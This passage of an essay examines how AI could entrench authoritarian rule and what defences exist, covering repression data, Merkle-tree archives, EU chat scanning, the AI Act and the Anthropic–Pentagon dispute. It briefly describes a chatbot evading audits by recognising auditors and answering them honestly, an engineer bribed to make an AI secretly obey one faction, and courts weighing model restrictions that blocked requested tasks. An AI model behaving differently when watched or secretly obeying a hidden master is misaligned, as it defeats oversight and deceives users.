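A ruler who has jailed or killed many opponents can expect to suffer badly if he loses power, so he tends to appoint loyal people over able ones. These loyalists make more mistakes and are less likely to tell him about his own. An AI adviser might be more honest, but only if the ruler tolerated unwelcome answers and censorship had not already ruined its data. Still, bad information often harms the population more than the regime. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions, yet he remained China's leader until he died in 1976. A world government could survive even worse mistakes, since it would have no rival to exploit them.

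The people around the ruler may also fight over the AI, and their struggle could be unusually dangerous. In an ordinary dictatorship, an ambitious minister can wait for the leader to die. But if the leader is about to give an AI system permanent instructions to prevent future power struggles, ministers, generals and the leader's own children may never get another chance. Each of them has a strong reason to act before the instructions become final, or to bribe an engineer to make the system secretly obey them.

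Foreign competition would continue unless one country pulled far ahead. To keep up in AI, a regime has to let its best engineers read foreign research and compare its products with foreign ones, so Caplan's dilemma would apply to these engineers as well as to future leaders. A regime that locked in a doctrine might also lock in harmful errors. Stalin's government, for example, suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories, which set back Soviet biology for decades.

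Control costs a country economic growth as well as money for salaries and computers. East German counties with more Stasi informers had lower incomes long after the Stasi had gone. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low or growth was weak, and that low income was strongly related to breakdowns caused by popular uprisings. But poverty doesn't always bring a regime down. The Kim family has stayed in power for decades in North Korea, a poor country next to a rich one. Economic pressure might also weaken if AI did most of a country's work. A ruler whose income came from machines, as some rulers' income now comes from oil, would have less reason to keep people educated and productive.

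Opponents can use AI too. A small group can use a downloaded model to translate foreign news, search leaked financial accounts for signs of corruption or write to people in minority languages. These tools help mainly in countries where people can still communicate with one another and act on what they learn. A government that controls the networks can cut its opponents off from them while still using AI itself.

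### What recent events show

There is a fair amount of evidence that AI strengthens existing autocracies, much less evidence that it has turned any democracy into an autocracy, and none yet that it can make a regime permanent. People who warn about AI and dictatorship often don't distinguish between these claims.

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports scores for digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. Between 2021 and 2025, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. The average is more useful, because the number of countries above it would stay the same if every country's score doubled.

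Feldstein and Joshi thought the spread of AI was a big factor in the increase, since falling prices have let poorer governments buy it. This is plausible, but a government can shut down the internet or jail a blogger without AI, so the scores alone can't show how much AI contributed. They also don't show that the governments became more secure, because a government may repress more when it feels threatened. The study of Chinese police forces by Beraja and colleagues is better evidence that AI helps autocracies, though it covers only facial recognition and ends in 2020.

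Leaders in three countries lost power despite these trends. In Bangladesh in 2024, students protested against a quota system for government jobs. The government cut the internet for several days and police killed hundreds of people, but the army was unwilling to keep shooting, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled. In Nepal in September 2025, the government blocked Facebook, YouTube and other platforms, which set off huge protests by young people already angry about corruption. The prime minister resigned within days. In Hungary in 2026, voters removed Viktor Orbán, who had been in power for 16 years and whose allies controlled much of the media. Feldstein and Joshi wrote that exposing corruption and opening new channels outside the state-controlled media contributed to his defeat.

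Hungary also fits an older pattern. In *Elections in autocracies*, Knutsen, Nygård and Wig studied 259 autocracies between 1946 and 2008 and found that elections made a regime more likely to fail in the short term, because they gave its opponents something to organise around. They argued that elections still helped regimes survive in the long run, by improving their ability to win people over and repress the rest. Orbán's government was never a closed autocracy, but it took a similar risk every four years. A totalitarian ruler could avoid that risk by never holding a real election.

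These three cases show that governments with digital tools of repression can still fall, even after trying to silence people online. They are much weaker evidence about AI. Feldstein and Joshi credited protesters' smartphones and social media accounts in Nepal and Bangladesh. None of the three governments is a good test of censorship and surveillance run by AI, because none was totalitarian and people in all three countries had ways of learning what others thought. The cases also include only governments that fell. In January 2026 Iran's forces fired on far larger crowds, and its government survived. In Bangladesh the outcome depended heavily on soldiers who did not want to shoot, and a far more capable AI might one day replace them.

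Among democracies, Feldstein and Joshi reported rising scores in the United States, Argentina and Italy, all from low starting levels. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and the platform that produced lists of suspects in Xinjiang. They found many of the same features enabling abuse in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. These shared features included gaps in regulation, pooled government data and staff who ignored the rules meant to keep people in charge of the systems.

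Sania and colleagues studied authoritarian practices, which can occur in any country, so their results do not show that a democracy has become an autocracy. They also looked at only six cases, all involving systems that were already well documented, so their results can't show how common the problem is. To show that AI had ended a democracy, researchers would need to find a country that stopped holding fair elections and have good reason to think it would have kept holding them without AI. That would be hard to establish in a country like Hungary, where Orbán weakened democracy for years mostly by ordinary means, such as changing the electoral rules and putting allies in charge of the media.

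Researchers can test some of the conditions necessary for AI to make a regime permanent, such as whether AI systems keep the same aims after retraining, whether they obey orders that human soldiers would refuse, and how quickly rivals catch up with a leading country. No election or uprising can settle whether AI could make a regime permanent. How long a regime lasts would also be a poor test, because North Korea's has already lasted 78 years, nearly all of them without modern AI.

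## What can prevent or undo it?

Most defences against information control work only if people set them up in advance. A library has to copy a newspaper before the government alters it, and people have to be using an encrypted app before the police want their messages. Each defence also blocks only part of the system. Encryption can keep the police from reading messages, but it doesn't help people find censored information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Even if an archive preserves an account of the massacre, a chatbot can still deny that it took place.

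### Records that reveal tampering

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 binary digits however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, but moving one comma changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a second document that has the same hash as the first. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so a forger who tried a trillion trillion documents a second would need around 10⁵³ seconds to find a match, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

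Anyone who had kept the hash of a newspaper could therefore have caught Winston Smith rewriting it. But few people would keep a separate hash for every document in a national library. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, reduces them all to one. With eight documents, it works like this:

1. The computer hashes each document, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
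3. It does the same again, which gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. It joins the last two and hashes them. The result is the root.

If someone alters document 3, h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root. Anyone who kept the old root can tell that the collection has changed.

The library can also prove that document 3 belongs to the collection without producing the other seven documents. It supplies document 3 and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. A reader hashes the document to get h₃, then combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and with h₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If this matches the root the reader already has, the document is genuine. Each extra hash doubles the number of documents the tree can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for 2²⁰ documents, or just over a million. Those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, about as much as a short email.

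A hash tree protects the record only if people outside the government hold its root, the single hash computed from all the documents. Otherwise a ministry could change a document, rebuild the tree and announce the new root as the original. In 1995 a company called Surety, which certifies the age of digital documents, began printing a hash in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* every week. To falsify Surety's records without being caught, a forger would have to replace that page in every library that kept the paper.

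Merkle trees already protect people against one kind of surveillance. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites, and created a false certificate for Google. Someone then used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. Google's engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, built on Merkle trees. A forger can still obtain a false certificate, but Chrome normally rejects it unless it appears in a log, where Google can see it.

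A Merkle tree shows only whether a document has changed since someone published the root. If a ministry records a false death toll on the first day, the tree protects the false figure as well as it would a true one. It also can't reveal what officials never wrote down or restore a document they destroyed.

### Keeping enough copies

Only another copy can replace a lost document. Since 1999 libraries have used a system from Stanford University called LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe". Each library keeps its own copy of the same journals, and the libraries' computers regularly compare hashes of these copies. If one library's copy differs from most of the others, the system replaces it with a copy that matches the majority. The same kind of majority vote could help a totalitarian regime preserve its aims, but the LOCKSS copies belong to institutions in different countries, so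 no single government can order all of them to change their copies.

The public web depends much more on the Internet Archive. An attack took the archive offline in 2024, and it also lost a copyright case against four book publishers and removed about 500,000 books from its lending library. Since 2025 *The New York Times* and other publishers have blocked its crawler because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archived copies. Publishers have a legitimate interest in being paid, but if they later rewrite an article, there may be no independent copy to compare it with.

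Copies abroad are of little use to people whose government blocks foreign sites, but someone can also bring copies in without the internet. All of English Wikipedia, with pictures, takes up roughly 100 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, though the person who carries it across the border still risks prison.

Records also matter after a regime has fallen. When East Germans occupied Stasi offices in the winter of 1989–90, they stopped officers from destroying the files and found about 16,000 sacks of documents that the officers had already torn up. People have been able to read their own files since 1992, and archivists have pieced some of the torn pages back together. A regime that encrypts its files could make them all unreadable in seconds by deleting the key, so whoever overthrows it may find much less evidence of what it did.

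### Encryption and the European scanning law

With end-to-end encryption, only the recipient's phone can unscramble a message, so even the company that carries it can't read it. But the company may know who wrote to whom and when, which could be enough to identify the organiser of a protest. Encryption also fails if the police get into a phone, or if one member of a group chat is an informant. A chatbot has to read a question to answer it, so encryption between phones doesn't hide what people ask it.

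Governments can also pass laws to bypass encryption. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), India can order large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message in serious criminal cases, and China requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse, known to its critics as Chat Control, that would have extended scanning to encrypted messages. An app can do this by checking pictures against a list of known illegal images on the phone, before encrypting them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, considers the matching technology effective and compatible with privacy. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that scanning on phones would in practice be bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The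 phone's owner can't see what is on the list, so a government that controlled the list could secretly add a protest leaflet.

By late November 2026, the EU's negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. A temporary regulation passed in July lets companies scan other messages until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that WhatsApp and Signal were exempt.

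The argument is now about unencrypted messages. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described it as a choice between letting companies scan all users' messages and requiring them to scan those of suspects. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known and new child abuse images, and for adults who approach children for sex. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with a judge's approval. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, negotiators failed to agree on private chats in September and scheduled another round for 8 December.

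The type of material matters because software can recognise a known image by matching it, but has to estimate whether a new image or conversation is criminal. If it wrongly flagged one in every thousand innocent messages, it would flag a million in every billion. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has campaigned against the law for years.

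### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned several methods of surveillance and manipulation since February 2025. Among other things, it forbids:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
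- building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's political opinions, race or religion from biometric data, such as their faces.

The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

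These rules have large gaps. The ban on inferring political opinions covers faces and other biometric data but not social media posts, whose use is restricted separately by European data-protection law. More importantly, the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore run a platform like Mali's without breaking the Act, though it would still have to respect its country's constitution and European human rights law.

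In the United States, the largest gap is still the data that agencies can buy without a warrant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI could combine this data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted them in 2025, but a state law doesn't bind federal agencies. Defenders of the practice point out that advertisers and foreign governments can buy much of the same data, so a ban would deny American investigators information that is available to others.

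### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can refuse to help with surveillance even where the law permits it. Anthropic's bans hindered some of the operators it caught, although several switched to open models. Companies have a harder time refusing their own governments.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the company's dispute with the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It was willing to help with foreign intelligence.

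Amodei argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. A promise to obey the law would therefore not be enough to prevent it. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. A Pentagon official later said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports President Trump, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may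 decline the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest on who should decide. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a company that can overrule the military is itself powerful and unaccountable. But "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard if the law is out of date, as Anthropic argued surveillance law was.

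On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

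On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though in her view the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. She found no evidence that the company could sabotage its models, since it couldn't access, alter or shut down the copies the Pentagon was using. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

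On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the law covered what a supplier did, whatever its motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term rather than Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations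 to fail.

Stanciuc reported that the majority concluded the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't alter the copies already in use doesn't settle whether they pose a risk, because every copy includes any restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude during training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings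 before.

Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The case also showed that Anthropic's restriction could do little by itself, because it was only a contract term, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. A restriction that Anthropic could enforce would have protected people better, but it would also have given the company the veto that the Pentagon objected to.

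A government needs only one willing supplier. If ten companies could do the work, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse is only 35 per cent. Companies may be less likely to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A government that can run a good enough open model on its own computers doesn't need any company's permission.

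### Checking what chatbots tell people

Outsiders can find censorship in a chatbot by testing it, as researchers have done with Chinese models. Testers need to use the same service and language as ordinary users, because the same model may answer differently on another service or in another language.

An audit can miss rare distortions. If a chatbot gives false answers to one question in a thousand, an auditor must ask about 3,000 random questions to have a 95 per cent chance of getting a false answer, and must then recognise that it is false. An auditor who suspects which subject the company has falsified may need only a few questions. People who remember a censored event can therefore help auditors, but they may be afraid to. A company could also evade an audit by recognising the auditors' accounts and giving them honest answers.

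Disclosure makes auditing easier. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX for Chinese state media because anyone can download the dataset. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary doesn't let outsiders search the text. After Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI began publishing the chatbot's standing instructions. Users still have to trust that the published instructions are the ones the company is using.

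Hashes could also let users check that they are talking to the version of a chatbot that auditors tested. Apple runs some of its AI features on servers whose software it records in a public, tamper-evident log. An iPhone sends data to one of these servers only if the server proves it is running software from the log. A chatbot company could log its model and instructions in the same way. Users would still have to trust the maker of the server's security hardware, and logging a biased model would not remove its bias.

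People can also compare answers from several models, though this helps much less if the models share gaps, as with the five channels that all ran one model. An open model someone has already downloaded keeps working even if the government cuts off the internet. But a secret police force can also keep using an open model after the developer objects, so restrictions on open models would take a tool from both the public and the police.

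### Defences that a controller could use

Some proposed defences would give a government new ways to control information, so it is useful to ask what a hostile successor could do with them. A dictator could immediately use an official list of forbidden images, or a database linking every account to a name. Keeping copies of a Merkle root in a thousand libraries, by contrast, gives nobody the power to decide what is true.

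Governments can misuse official labels for false statements. Since 2019, Singapore's ministers have been able to order people to attach a correction to a statement that a minister considers false. The government points out that readers can still see the original statement and that its author can challenge the order in court. But ministers can judge claims about their own government, and a totalitarian government could use the same power to attach the official version to every true report.

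Users can label misleading posts instead of the government. On X, users write notes on such posts, and the platform shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. This makes it harder for one political camp to control the labels, but many accurate notes never appear because the two sides can't agree. Many AI accounts might also pretend to belong to both sides, so the system needs a way to tell which users are real people.

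An obvious safeguard is to check people's identities before they post online, as South Korea required large websites to do for comments from 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, partly because it found little sign that the law had reduced illegal posts. Under a harsher government, the police could have used the identity records to find out who wrote each comment.

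In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a less intrusive check called personhood credentials. An organisation confirms once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential and have not already used it to open an account there. The website does not learn their name, and websites cannot link their accounts. This would limit fake crowds without creating a list of who wrote what. People could still sell or lend their credentials, and a government that was the only issuer could silence critics by refusing them credentials. Adler and colleagues therefore wanted people to have a choice of several issuers.
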